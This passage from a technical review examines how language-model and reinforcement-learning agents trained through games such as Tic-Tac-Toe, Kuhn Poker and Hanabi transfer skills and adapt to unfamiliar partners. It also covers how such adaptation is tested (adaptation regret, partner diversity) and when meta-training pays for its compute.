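$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0,$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the result of that game: 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that loses, draws and then wins receives −10, 10 and 10. An agent that wins all three receives 10, 0 and 0. Both total 10, because every result except the last is added once and subtracted once. In the formula from Beck and colleagues, this corresponds to $H=3$ and $K=2$, two practice games followed by one that counts.

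The cancellation is only partial in training, because Yang and colleagues discount later games by a factor of 0.6. Ignoring the discount within games, 40 per cent of the first game's result still counts towards the credit for that game's moves. The agent therefore has some reason to win early as well as to gather information.

Yang and colleagues also changed how they evaluate results during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to better-than-average results. If the average covers all opponents, careless play against a random player can look good, because most of those games end in a win. MAGE compares each game only with others against the same opponent. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this raised success from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent.

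The table gives success rates in per cent. The Tic-Tac-Toe opponent searches ahead by simulating 100 possible continuations before each move.

| Method | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 3.9 | 64.8 |
| Prompting with written reflections, no training | 24.2 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 65.6 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Every score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests each method had 128 test runs. If so, MAGE succeeded 86 times in Tic-Tac-Toe, LaMer 77 times and ordinary reinforcement learning 53 times. Two equally good methods would differ by nine or more successes about one time in four, so the evidence that MAGE's reward improves on LaMer's is weak. The lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is too large to be due to chance. A run counts as a success, though, if the agent wins at least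 once within a set number of games, as with LaMer.

Kuhn Poker cannot distinguish between the methods, because a model with no training scored within one point of the 65.6 per cent that Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. One point is a single run in a test of 128. The only sizeable difference in the Kuhn Poker results is LaMer's lower score.

### Learning the game or learning the opponent

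Yang and colleagues also tested MAGE against opponents that were not in training. The new Tic-Tac-Toe opponent was a stronger version of one from training, with 1,000 simulations per move instead of 100. MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2 per cent in the first game to 100 per cent in the last. But a careful player can always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe against any opponent, so MAGE could have improved by learning to avoid mistakes, without learning anything about how this opponent plays.

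The new poker opponent played close to a Nash equilibrium, and MAGE reached 50.8 per cent against it, which Yang and colleagues report as the maximum possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player has no weakness to exploit. The test therefore shows that MAGE plays well against a strong opponent, but it cannot show whether MAGE finds and exploits an opponent's weaknesses.

An example reflection from Yang and colleagues also supports this. After a bad game of Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent noted that it had made illegal moves and planned to start in the centre next time, which is good advice against any opponent.

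The varied pool also did not help against the main test opponent, the 100-simulation player. An agent trained only against that player did slightly better against it than MAGE did, although MAGE reached its best result sooner against the stronger version. When Yang and colleagues shifted the pool towards players with fixed patterns, success fell from 67.2 to 57.8 per cent.

A better test of adaptation would use an opponent with a weakness that no training opponent had, such as never blocking a diagonal. An agent that adapts to its opponent should exploit that weakness by the third game, and should do worse if someone replaces its reflections with ones it wrote about a different player. Small recurrent networks have passed harder tests of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they found a best response within one episode by inferring their co-player's strategy in context.

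### From board games to mathematics

Playing games might also train abilities that are useful elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources they value differently. The model plays both sides and receives a reward only when the game ends. Liu and colleagues then test it, with no further training, on eight sets of exam questions, mostly competition mathematics, with some science and general knowledge.

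Self-play creates a difficulty here because the two roles aren't equal. The first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has an advantage, so its wins are less informative than the second player's. SPIRAL subtracts a running average for each role in each game:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

$R_p$ is the result for role $p$ in game $G$, and $b_{G,p}$ is that role's recent average. If first players have been averaging 0.4 and second players −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for a first player and 1.4 for a second player. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on the exam questions fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the correction, its exam average rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

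The next table gives the average score over the eight sets of questions. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | No game training | Imitating expert games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
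| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. Ordinary training may therefore also teach much of what the base models learned from the games, such as working through a problem in steps and giving the answer in the required form.

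Liu and colleagues' game results support this reading. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7 per cent of matches across six games, the SPIRAL model 59.5 per cent, and an instruction-tuned model with no game training 57.6 per cent. In Pig Dice, a simple dice game, the base model won 0.2 per cent of matches and the instruction-tuned model 97.6 per cent, a gap that better strategy can hardly explain. In Simple Negotiation, the SPIRAL training game that depends most on understanding the other player, the SPIRAL model won 33.2 per cent and the instruction-tuned model 46.2 per cent.

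Some controls do show that the kind of game training matters. Playing against random opponents made the model worse. Playing against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains stalled as the agent learned to beat that opponent without improving much on the exam questions. In self-play, the opponent was always about as strong as the learner, so the win rate stayed near 50 per cent.

To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. Neither method is specific to dealing with another player.

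### Rewarding abstract reasoning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, built on SPIRAL and used the same three games. They argue that a win can come from a habit that is useless elsewhere, such as betting whenever one holds a king. In their method, GPT-4 scores the reasoning in a sample of the games, and the other games in the same batch receive the average score. Training then uses

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

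in place of SPIRAL's advantage $A_{\text{game}}$. The coefficient $\varphi$, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is. The term $\psi$, from −1 to 1, measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. Suppose a player wins with an advantage of 0.6. If its reasoning consists of poker lore, with $\varphi=0$ and $\psi=0$, the win teaches the model nothing. If it lists the possible cases and compares their expected values, with $\varphi=1$ and $\psi=0.5$, the win counts for 0.7.

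Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their method, Stratagem, and with SPIRAL's published code. Their results on the same eight sets of questions average 33.1 without game training, 37.5 with SPIRAL and 43.3 with Stratagem. On a ninth test, writing short programs, the scores were 67.9, 77.4 and 77.9 per cent, in the same order.

When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL, it gained 4.4 points on the eight sets, less than half the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported, and its score on one mathematics competition fell from 50 to 45 per cent. Stratagem's average is slightly below the 44.5 of the original SPIRAL run, so the rerun of SPIRAL differs from the original by as much as it differs from Stratagem. Feng and colleagues used two graphics processors where Liu and colleagues used eight, so the scale of training may explain some of the gap between the two SPIRAL runs.

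Several of the larger gains also come from tests with few questions. Stratagem raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10 to 20 per cent, which is a rise from three correct answers to six out of 30.

Stratagem's scoring rules also discourage learning about opponents. GPT-4's instructions give a remark beginning "Opponents usually..." as an example of reasoning that deserves the lowest mark for principle, because it relies on experience of the game. Adapting to the opponent counts towards $\psi$, but carries only a quarter of the weight. This is sensible if the aim is better mathematics, but it also means that any skill Stratagem transfers is, by design, mostly general reasoning.

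### Coordination or general reasoning

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) went further towards testing whether social skills transfer. The training games were Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Starting from Qwen3-4B, the researchers trained one generalist on all three games and one specialist on each.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on seven sets of mathematics and science questions in three settings. In the first, the model answered alone; in MAD, models argued opposite sides before a judge; and in AutoGen, they worked on the answer together. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the untrained model's average. They also tested SPIRAL.

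| Trained on | Answering alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| All three | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| SPIRAL | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

SPIRAL gained most when answering alone, as expected if it mainly improved general reasoning. The generalist gained more when working with other models than alone, which hints that it learned something beyond general reasoning. But when models worked together, the Hanabi specialist tied with the poker specialist, which had never played a cooperative game. If cooperation in Hanabi carried over to cooperation on exam questions, the Hanabi specialist should have done better.

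The differences are also small and partly depend on a handful of questions. The generalist's 3.0-point gain in AutoGen is an average over seven equally weighted question sets, and 2.1 points of it come from just five more correct answers: three out of 30 in one mathematics competition and two out of 40 in another. The comparison between settings is shaky too. On one set of algebra questions, the untrained model scored 39.8 per cent alone and 85.0 per cent in AutoGen. A second opinion seems unlikely to help that much, so the settings probably differ in other ways.

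Yuan and colleagues sorted the failures in debates on hard science questions by type. With training, failures such as ignoring the other agent's input or drifting off the task fell by 11.5 per cent, and formatting and similar errors fell by about 7 per cent. They also quote a Hanabi-specialist agent that, in AutoGen, noted that its collaborator had not ended the conversation and raised the possibility that the collaborator was unsure of its answer. This resembles inferring a partner's intentions from its hints in Hanabi, though a single quotation can't show how often it happens or whether it helps.

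*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities more clearly with a test on held-out games. It compares several models' normalised scores on Simple Hanabi, a harder version of Mini Hanabi.

| Model | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.53 |
| SPIRAL, 4B | 55.55 |
| MARSHAL, 4B | 65.65 |
| Strat-Reasoner, 4B | 68.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.35 |

Training on competitive games improved SPIRAL's mathematics but not its cooperative play. MARSHAL gained ten points in cooperative play, enough to match a model eight times its size without this training. General reasoning and cooperation can evidently improve separately. However, MARSHAL had trained on a smaller version of the test game, so the result shows transfer from one form of Hanabi to another, not to cooperation in general. Yuan and colleagues' figures, on a different scale, also suggest that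 most of the gain did not need cooperative training. Their Hanabi specialist scored 33.93 in Simple Hanabi, while the specialists in Tic-Tac-Toe and poker scored 29.75 and 29.35.

The method from He and colleagues tries to train social reasoning directly. Before each move, the agent writes what it thinks the other player intended by its last move, what move the other player expects from it, its own intention, and its prediction of the other player's next move. During training, a language model compares three of these with what the other player wrote or did, and the average match becomes part of the learning signal. In Mini Hanabi, agents trained without this signal improved no further than the baseline. The other player learns alongside the agent, though, so accurate guesses may partly reflect familiarity with one partner's way of thinking. The agents also did best when they played in the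 same position as in training, first or second.

To determine what transferred, we would need a control in which the model trains for equally long on single-player puzzles. If its mathematics improved as much, the other player was not important to the gain. Liu and colleagues cite one reason to expect this result. An earlier method, ViGaL, improved models' mathematics by training them on visual games with no opponent.

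*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of roughly this kind. Its main training games require each player to reason about the other. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 20 Questions and a city-guessing game, which call for deduction but not for predicting what the other player will do. One of the main games is cooperative: a speaker and a listener see the same objects, and the speaker names one feature at a time until the listener can identify the target. If the speaker says "circle", a literal listener considers every circle a possible target. A listener who considers why the speaker chose that word can also rule out circles that a sensible speaker would have described differently. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word.

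Their learning method, FoPO, anticipates the other player's next update, as LOLA does, but uses an approximation that needs less computation and suits large networks. They report that models trained with FoPO did substantially better than models trained with standard methods on γ-bench, a collection of multi-agent games outside the training set.

Luo and Li's four pairings of trained and untrained agents would also work in AutoGen, where they would separate better reasoning from skill at working with others. If the trained model raises the score by the same amount with either partner and when it answers alone, better reasoning is enough to explain the gain. If it helps an untrained partner more than its solo gain predicts, it has learned something about working with others.

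### Unfamiliar opponents and partners

Training against a fixed opponent was a mild handicap for MAGE but a severe one in Yuan and colleagues' study. Their Tic-Tac-Toe specialist scored 88.0 moving first when trained against a fixed expert and 75.3 when trained by self-play. In Connect Four, a larger relative of Tic-Tac-Toe that neither version had trained on, the fixed-expert version scored 20.4 and the self-play version 30.7. A poker specialist trained against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, where the self-play version scored 69.9 moving first. These uniform zeros suggest that the model could no longer produce legal moves in any game but poker.

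The choice of test opponent can hide large differences between agents. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Liu and colleagues' three specialists seemed about equally good at Pig Dice, which none had trained on, winning between 97.6 and 98.8 per cent of their games. When the specialists played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7 per cent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 per cent.

Feng and colleagues also tested their agents against Gemini 2.0 Flash in three unfamiliar games. Stratagem scored higher than SPIRAL in all of them, by 20 points in Snake, 20 in Pig Dice and 8 in Truth and Deception, a bluffing game. They ran only ten matches per game, so a 20-point gap is a difference of two matches.

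These tests are all competitive. For cooperative play, Yuan and colleagues paired each Hanabi agent only with a copy of itself, which hides incompatible conventions. Zand and colleagues' results showed that such incompatibility matters a great deal in Hanabi.

Language models may have an advantage in working with new partners, if ideas shared through human text explain why the programs in Chirra and colleagues' kitchens worked so well together. Self-play could erode that advantage, because two copies of one model can come to rely on signals that only they understand. Training two copies of Qwen3-4B separately by self-play on Mini Hanabi and then pairing them would test this. Pairing each copy with the untrained model would show whether training had made it a better partner for others or only for itself.

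## Testing whether an agent adapts

To test whether an agent adapts to an unfamiliar partner, a tester has to let them keep playing together, record how the agent's score changes, and know what score was possible. The score from the first game shows how well training prepared the agent, but not whether it would learn from more games.

### The procedure

The tester first names what is new to the agent: the layout, co-players, team size, payoffs or whole domain. Changing one of these at a time makes a low score easier to explain.

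Whatever is meant to be new in the test must stay out of both training and tuning. A designer who tries twenty learning rates and keeps the one that works best with the test partners has indirectly trained on those partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by keeping its Hanabi test partners on a private server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games.

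Holding out test material is harder when the agent relies on a language model, which may have read about the test. Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models on the conventions that a community of Hanabi players has written down. The models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recalling the conventions, and correctly answered 42 to 75 per cent of the questions about applying them. Chirra and colleagues also designed two new Overcooked kitchens, which no model could have read about, and programs written by different models still worked well together there.

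The co-players should come from algorithms other than the agent's own, and each should be able to play well with some partner. At least one should be rigid, because when two flexible agents score well together, it is unclear which of them adjusted. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by pairing each of two kinds of agent with a third, much less flexible kind. The kind that scored higher with the inflexible partner was probably more adaptable. Rigid partners alone are not enough, because the copying agent in the door game scores 9.5 with them but only 5 with another copier.

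Next, the tester sets how many games the agent may play with each new partner, and whether it may take gradient steps or only remember what happened. The report should give the score at several points, such as before any play and after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 games.

Three other scores belong on the same graph. The first is the same agent's score without adaptation, with its weights frozen and its memory cleared between games. If this matches the adapting agent's score, adaptation added nothing. The second is the score of an untrained agent given the same number of games, which shows whether the earlier training helped. The third is the ceiling, the score of a best response trained with that partner until it stops improving.

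### Adaptation regret

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, condense the learning curve into one number, the adaptation regret. For learner $i$ and a fixed partner $j$ over $T$ games, it is

$$R_T(i,j)=T\,C_j^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{ij}^t\Big].$$

$C_j^*$ is the score ceiling for partner $j$, and $C_{ij}^t$ is the score that the learner and that partner get in game $t$. Regret is therefore the total points the learner missed while adapting. Averaging regret over partners gives one figure for each learner.

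Suppose two learners each play 1,000 games of Hanabi with a ceiling of 25. One starts at 5 points and rises steadily to 20, averaging 12.5. The other scores 12.5 throughout. Both fall short of the ceiling by an average of 12.5 points per game, so both have a regret of 12,500, although only the first has learned anything. The table also shows what happens if the tester stops earlier, or continues while the first learner stays at 20.

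| | Rising learner | Stuck learner |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the first game | 5 | 12.5 |
| Score after 1,000 games | 20 | 12.5 |
| Regret over 500 games | 8,125 | 6,250 |
| Regret over 1,000 games | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Regret over 2,000 games | 17,500 | 25,000 |

Whether the learner that improves during the test looks worse, equal or better depends on when the test ends, so a tester who reports regret should also show the learning curve.

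Nekoei and colleagues used the game's maximum score, 25, as the ceiling. They also considered using the partner's best-response score or the score it gets with a copy of itself. The choice cannot change which of two learners has the lower regret with a given partner, because the same ceiling applies to both. It does change how large the difference looks. If two learners average 16 and 12 over 1,000 games, their regrets are 9,000 and 13,000 with a ceiling of 25, but 4,000 and 8,000 with a ceiling of 20, which makes the first learner seem twice as good.

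All three ceilings have drawbacks. Some shuffles of the Hanabi deck make a score of 25 impossible, so even perfect play leaves some regret. A partner's score with its own copy can be too low. One of Chirra and colleagues' agents averaged 21.97 with a Hanabi program that averages 21.05 with itself, which would make the agent's regret negative. A best response is the most meaningful ceiling, but it takes a separate training run for every partner, and that run may not find the best response.

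### How different the partners are

A learner can have low regret simply because all its test partners play alike. Nekoei and colleagues therefore measure how diverse a set of $n$ partners is:

$$D=1-\frac{\bar C}{25},\qquad \bar C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the score partners $i$ and $j$ get when they play together, and $\bar C$ is the average over all pairs of different partners. $D$ is 0 if every pair gets the maximum score and 1 if every pair scores 0. Players who move at random would also score close to 0 together, so Nekoei and colleagues require each partner to be strong as well, and they measure strength as the partner's ceiling divided by 25.

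In the door game, the maximum in the formula is 10 instead of 25. With two partners that always go left and two that always go right, four of the 12 ordered pairs match every time and the other eight never match, so $D$ is $1-4/12$, or about 0.67. With one partner of each kind, $D$ is 1, and with three of each it is 0.6. $D$ differs even though all three sets contain the same two conventions, so its values are comparable only between sets of similar size.

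$D$ doesn't distinguish between the reasons partners fail together, either. Gessler and colleagues found that many low scores between separately trained Overcooked agents came from unfamiliar situations, not incompatible conventions, and both affect $D$ in the same way. $D$ also compares partners only with each other, so a very diverse set can still include a partner that closely resembles those the learner trained with.

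### The 2023 Hanabi benchmark

Nekoei and colleagues tested five trained learners on three sets of partners with different levels of diversity. Three of the learners each used a single method. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates how many points each action will lead to and treats the other player as part of the environment. Value decomposition learns one estimate for the team, the sum of the players' estimates. Off-belief learning, then the leading method for playing with strangers, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, at first a random one, so that it doesn't treat them as a private code. The other two learners added Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, to independent Q-learning and value decomposition respectively.

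The partners stayed fixed while each learner continued training with them by independent Q-learning. Nekoei and colleagues averaged 1,000 games for each point on the curves.

The off-belief learner did badly at first with partners trained in other ways and needed millions of games to adjust to them. In most cases, plain independent Q-learning adapted as quickly. With the most diverse set of partners, both methods started from the same score, Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it after about 200,000. With the other two sets, off-belief learning scored lower after 20,000 games, but it had also started much lower, so that score alone is weak evidence of how fast it learned. Adding Other-Play made both of the simpler methods worse.

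Settings that worked well for the original training did not always work well for adaptation. Running fewer games in parallel, which gives more updates per game played, helped up to a point, and a slightly higher learning rate than in training worked better. Even with careful tuning, none of the methods adapted well in fewer than thousands of games.

None of these agents had been meta-trained, so the benchmark did not test how well meta-learning works in Hanabi. It showed that an agent that coordinates well with others trained by the same method does not necessarily adapt quickly to other partners. All five learners were also pre-trained, so the comparison does not show how much pre-training helped compared with starting from scratch.

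### Hanabi with new partners since then

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to raise the score in the first game. Sudhakar and colleagues described Hanabi to their agent in text, so that one network could play with two to five players. Although the agent trained only by self-play, it scored about as well with separately trained versions of itself as with a copy of itself. It also worked with agents trained with other algorithms that couldn't work with each other. Training on all team sizes made it play better with those agents than training on one size did. A version that read the text but kept the usual fixed list of actions did worse, so the text alone does not explain the improvement.

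Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge moved testing closer to human partners. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site and trained networks to imitate the players. Networks trained only by imitation lost all their lives, which scores zero, in 71 per cent of three-player games. Further self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style, cut that to 0.27 per cent. The resulting agents, called human proxies, still predicted the human move 63 per cent of the time in two-player games and gave hints about as often as people did.

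Entrants receive 3,079 of the recorded games, 1,858 of them with two players. Dizdarević and colleagues see this as few-shot adaptation, in which the agent learns from a few examples of how its partners behave before it meets them. At the launch, the recordings did not help much. Off-belief learning, which used no human data, averaged 21.04 with the two-player proxies, while the best method that used the recordings averaged 19.41. Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.01, although it had trained with 144 partners. The proxies averaged 22.76 when paired with themselves. In three-player games, the best entrant was the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 14.62 when given the site's conventions, compared with an average of 20.86 for the three-player proxies.

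Chirra and colleagues published much better results in November 2026. As in Overcooked, language models wrote programs to play the game, with or without a description of the players' basic conventions. The researchers then trained a recurrent network by self-play and gave it an extra incentive to choose the same moves as one of these programs. The table shows average scores in two-player games. The Hanabi community wrote the rule-following bot to play by the same basic conventions.

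| Agent | Own copy | Other training runs | Human proxies | Rule-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
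| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The guided network scored best with both kinds of unfamiliar partner, and its score with its own kind barely dropped. Its 21.75 is not comparable with the 21.04 from 2025. Chirra and colleagues measured 19.70 for off-belief learning with the proxies and 23.80 for the proxies with themselves, so the two studies' conditions evidently differed.

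All these scores are zero-shot. The guided network learns its partners' habits from a written description rather than by playing with them. This is very useful when the partner follows published rules, but neither study measured how much an agent improves over repeated games with a partner whose rules nobody has written down. The closest result is still from Zand and colleagues, whose agent improved over four games by inferring which known policy its partner most resembled.

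### How a test can mislead

Separately trained agents may work well together because they all learned the same convention. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) show in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random, can cause this. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers or take a safe option. They score 2 if they pull the same lever, -2 if they pull different levers, and 1 if either takes the safe option. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play settle on one lever or the other, and agents from different pairs average 0 when they play together. With a large enough bonus, the agents in every training run learn to prefer the safe option, so they are all compatible.

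Forkel and colleagues prove that, for policies that store a separate probability for each choice, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point. This is a good way to make separate runs compatible. In Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results, agents trained with such a bonus scored almost nine points higher than plain self-play agents when paired with agents from other runs, but no higher when paired with the human proxies. A large drop in score from partners trained with the same method to partners from elsewhere indicates a shared convention.

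Language models can rely on a hidden convention in the same way. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other which. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", so two copies of it did well. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog", and the two models together scored well below the 5 points they could have had by accepting a penalty to reveal the animal. Several models behaved differently when only the light's labels changed, from on or off to red or blue. A tester can relabel a game this way to find out whether an agent's success depends on names.

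Changing an agent's code matters less than changing its training method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, a cooperative card game, with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, and agents from the same version scored 4.89. Testing agents from separate runs of one program may therefore be a fair substitute for testing agents from separate teams that use the same method, at least for this method and game, but not for testing partners built another way.

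When an agent without adaptation scores nearly as well as the adapting one, it is a sign that the test tasks resemble the training tasks. It may also be that only one test partner resembles those in training. Nekoei and colleagues included an off-belief agent among their partners, and they say this helps explain why the off-belief learner reached the highest final score. Reporting the score with each partner separately would reveal such cases.

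When a test is too easy, all methods score near the maximum. In two of the standard Overcooked kitchens, plain self-play agents did as well with strangers as with their own partners, and in Kuhn Poker an untrained language model was within a point of the maximum. A game's structure can show in advance that a test may be too easy. Gessler and colleagues point out that if a game always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, a team can play perfectly by following a memorised sequence of moves. Agents need to watch each other only if chance or private information makes the right move depend on what has happened.

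A small number of training runs can also distort the result. In one of Wolski and colleagues' versions, three of the eight runs produced clearly weaker agents. A random sample of three of those runs would have an 18 per cent chance of including no weak agent and a 29 per cent chance of including at least two. Pairing every agent with every other does not solve the problem, because the three weak agents take part in 18 of the 28 pairings. Pairings that share an agent are not independent, so treating all 28 as separate measurements makes the result look more certain than it is. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pairing when estimating the error.

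Averages can hide the same kind of split between games. The Other-Play entry in Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge had a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19, because it usually did well but sometimes failed completely. DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions, had a mean of 9.91 and a median of 0 in two-player games.

People may also dislike playing with an agent that scores well, and only asking them will reveal this. Nekoei and colleagues cite a study in which people scored equally well with a rule-based Hanabi agent and one trained by Other-Play, but strongly preferred the rule-based agent and found the learned one hard to understand and trust. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes another study, with 246 completed surveys, in which 41 per cent of people who played with an agent that read meaning into hints thought it was human, compared with 24 per cent for a comparison agent. Overcooked players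 also preferred an agent that did not have the highest score.

People's opinions of a partner may depend on whether they know they are playing with a machine. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) hid this in a test by giving everyone random usernames and making the agents wait before they moved. In games with strangers, two agents outscored human experts who each had more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience. The experts scored noticeably higher than the agents when the stranger was another expert, though the differences are uncertain because each group had few games. The agents' advantage came mainly from games with less skilled players, which an overall average would have hidden.

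## Counting the data and compute saved

A learning curve shows how much play an agent needs on a new task, but not the data and compute already used in meta-training. Whether meta-training saves data and compute overall depends on how many new tasks there will be and how much each would need without it.

### The break-even point

Let $M$ be the cost of meta-training, $S$ the cost of training an agent from scratch on one new task, and $A$ the cost of adapting the meta-trained agent to that task. For $n$ new tasks, the designer pays $M+nA$ with meta-training and $nS$ without it. The two totals are equal at

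$$n^*=\frac{M}{S-A},$$

and meta-training is cheaper for any larger number of tasks. All three costs must be in the same unit, such as steps of play or hours of computing, and both agents must end up with the same score. If $A$ is as large as $S$, meta-training never pays.

CEC, which trains one agent by self-play across generated Overcooked kitchens, has the clearest published figures. It has no separate inner loop, but Jha and colleagues describe its recurrent network as a basic form of meta-learning, and the formula applies to any training done before the new tasks arrive. They trained CEC for 3 billion steps, which takes at least five hours at their simulator's top speed of 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the agent for one kitchen took another 100 million steps, or about ten minutes at that speed.

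Jha and colleagues also gave every competing method 3 billion steps. If training from scratch on a new kitchen needs that many, CEC saves 2.9 billion steps per kitchen and $n^*$ is 1.03, so it uses fewer total steps from the second kitchen onward. But the 3 billion steps were a fixed budget chosen for a fair comparison, not a measurement of what one kitchen needs. If 300 million steps were enough, which is only a guess, $n^*$ would be 15. The table gives the break-even number of kitchens for several values of $S$, with and without fine-tuning.

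| Steps to learn one kitchen from scratch | CEC fine-tuned for each kitchen | CEC used as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.03 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 3 |
| 300 million | 15 | 10 |
| 150 million | 60 | 20 |
| 100 million | Never | 30 |

The break-even number is very sensitive to $S$ when $S$ is close to $A$. Halving $S$ from 300 to 150 million steps makes it four times as large.

The simulator's speed, by contrast, does not change the number of kitchens needed to break even, as long as it is the same for all three compute totals. Zhang and colleagues, who generated kitchens by the same method as CEC, trained at about 30,000 steps a second, less than a fifth of CEC's top speed. At that rate CEC's training would take 28 hours and its fine-tuning nearly an hour.

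The formula assumes equal scores, but the scores here differ. The fine-tuned CEC agents beat Fictitious Co-Play with unfamiliar partners, so the formula understates their advantage. E3T beat CEC with people, so the formula overstates CEC's advantage in that comparison. Jha and colleagues stopped training CEC at 3 billion steps because of cost and time, while it was still improving, so $M$ covers only that unfinished training.

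### Costs outside the formula

CEC needs no partner population, which keeps $M$ low. CECP, which varies partners as well as kitchens, trains six partner agents and then the cooperator, each for 3 billion steps. The total of 21 billion steps would take about eight days on one processor at Zhang and colleagues' speed. They used a cluster, where training the partners took about a day and training the cooperator took about another. Two more agents, used only as test partners, took another 6 billion steps.

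Whether CECP saves training steps depends on the method it is compared with. If plain self-play could learn each kitchen in 300 million steps, CECP would break even after 70 kitchens. But plain self-play does badly with unfamiliar partners, so a fairer comparison is a population method such as Fictitious Co-Play, which needs new partners for every kitchen. If each kitchen required training six partners and a cooperator, at 3 billion steps per agent, CECP would break even after one kitchen.

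A count of steps doesn't include the time people spend building the task generator. CEC's generator has to guarantee that every kitchen is workable, which in two of the five floor plans means putting one cook on each side of a divider. Writing a generator is manageable for a grid kitchen, but for many real settings nobody knows how to generate realistic variations.

Tuning can increase any of the three quantities. If a designer tries ten settings for meta-training and keeps the best, $M$ is ten times what the final run alone used. Methods that train separately for each task may also need tuning for each task, which increases $S$. For example, Kang and colleagues tuned state-blocking agents separately for each kitchen.

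Some new tasks will also fall outside the training family. Suppose a fraction $q$ of them do, and the designer discovers this only after trying to adapt and must then train from scratch. The average saving per task drops from $S-A$ to $(1-q)S-A$. With $S$ at 300 million steps and $A$ at 100 million, CEC's break-even number doubles from 15 to 30 if a third of new kitchens fall outside the family, and CEC never breaks even if two thirds do. A wider training family leaves fewer tasks outside it, and Hidaoui and colleagues found that scores on new warehouse tasks rose almost steadily as they added training tasks.

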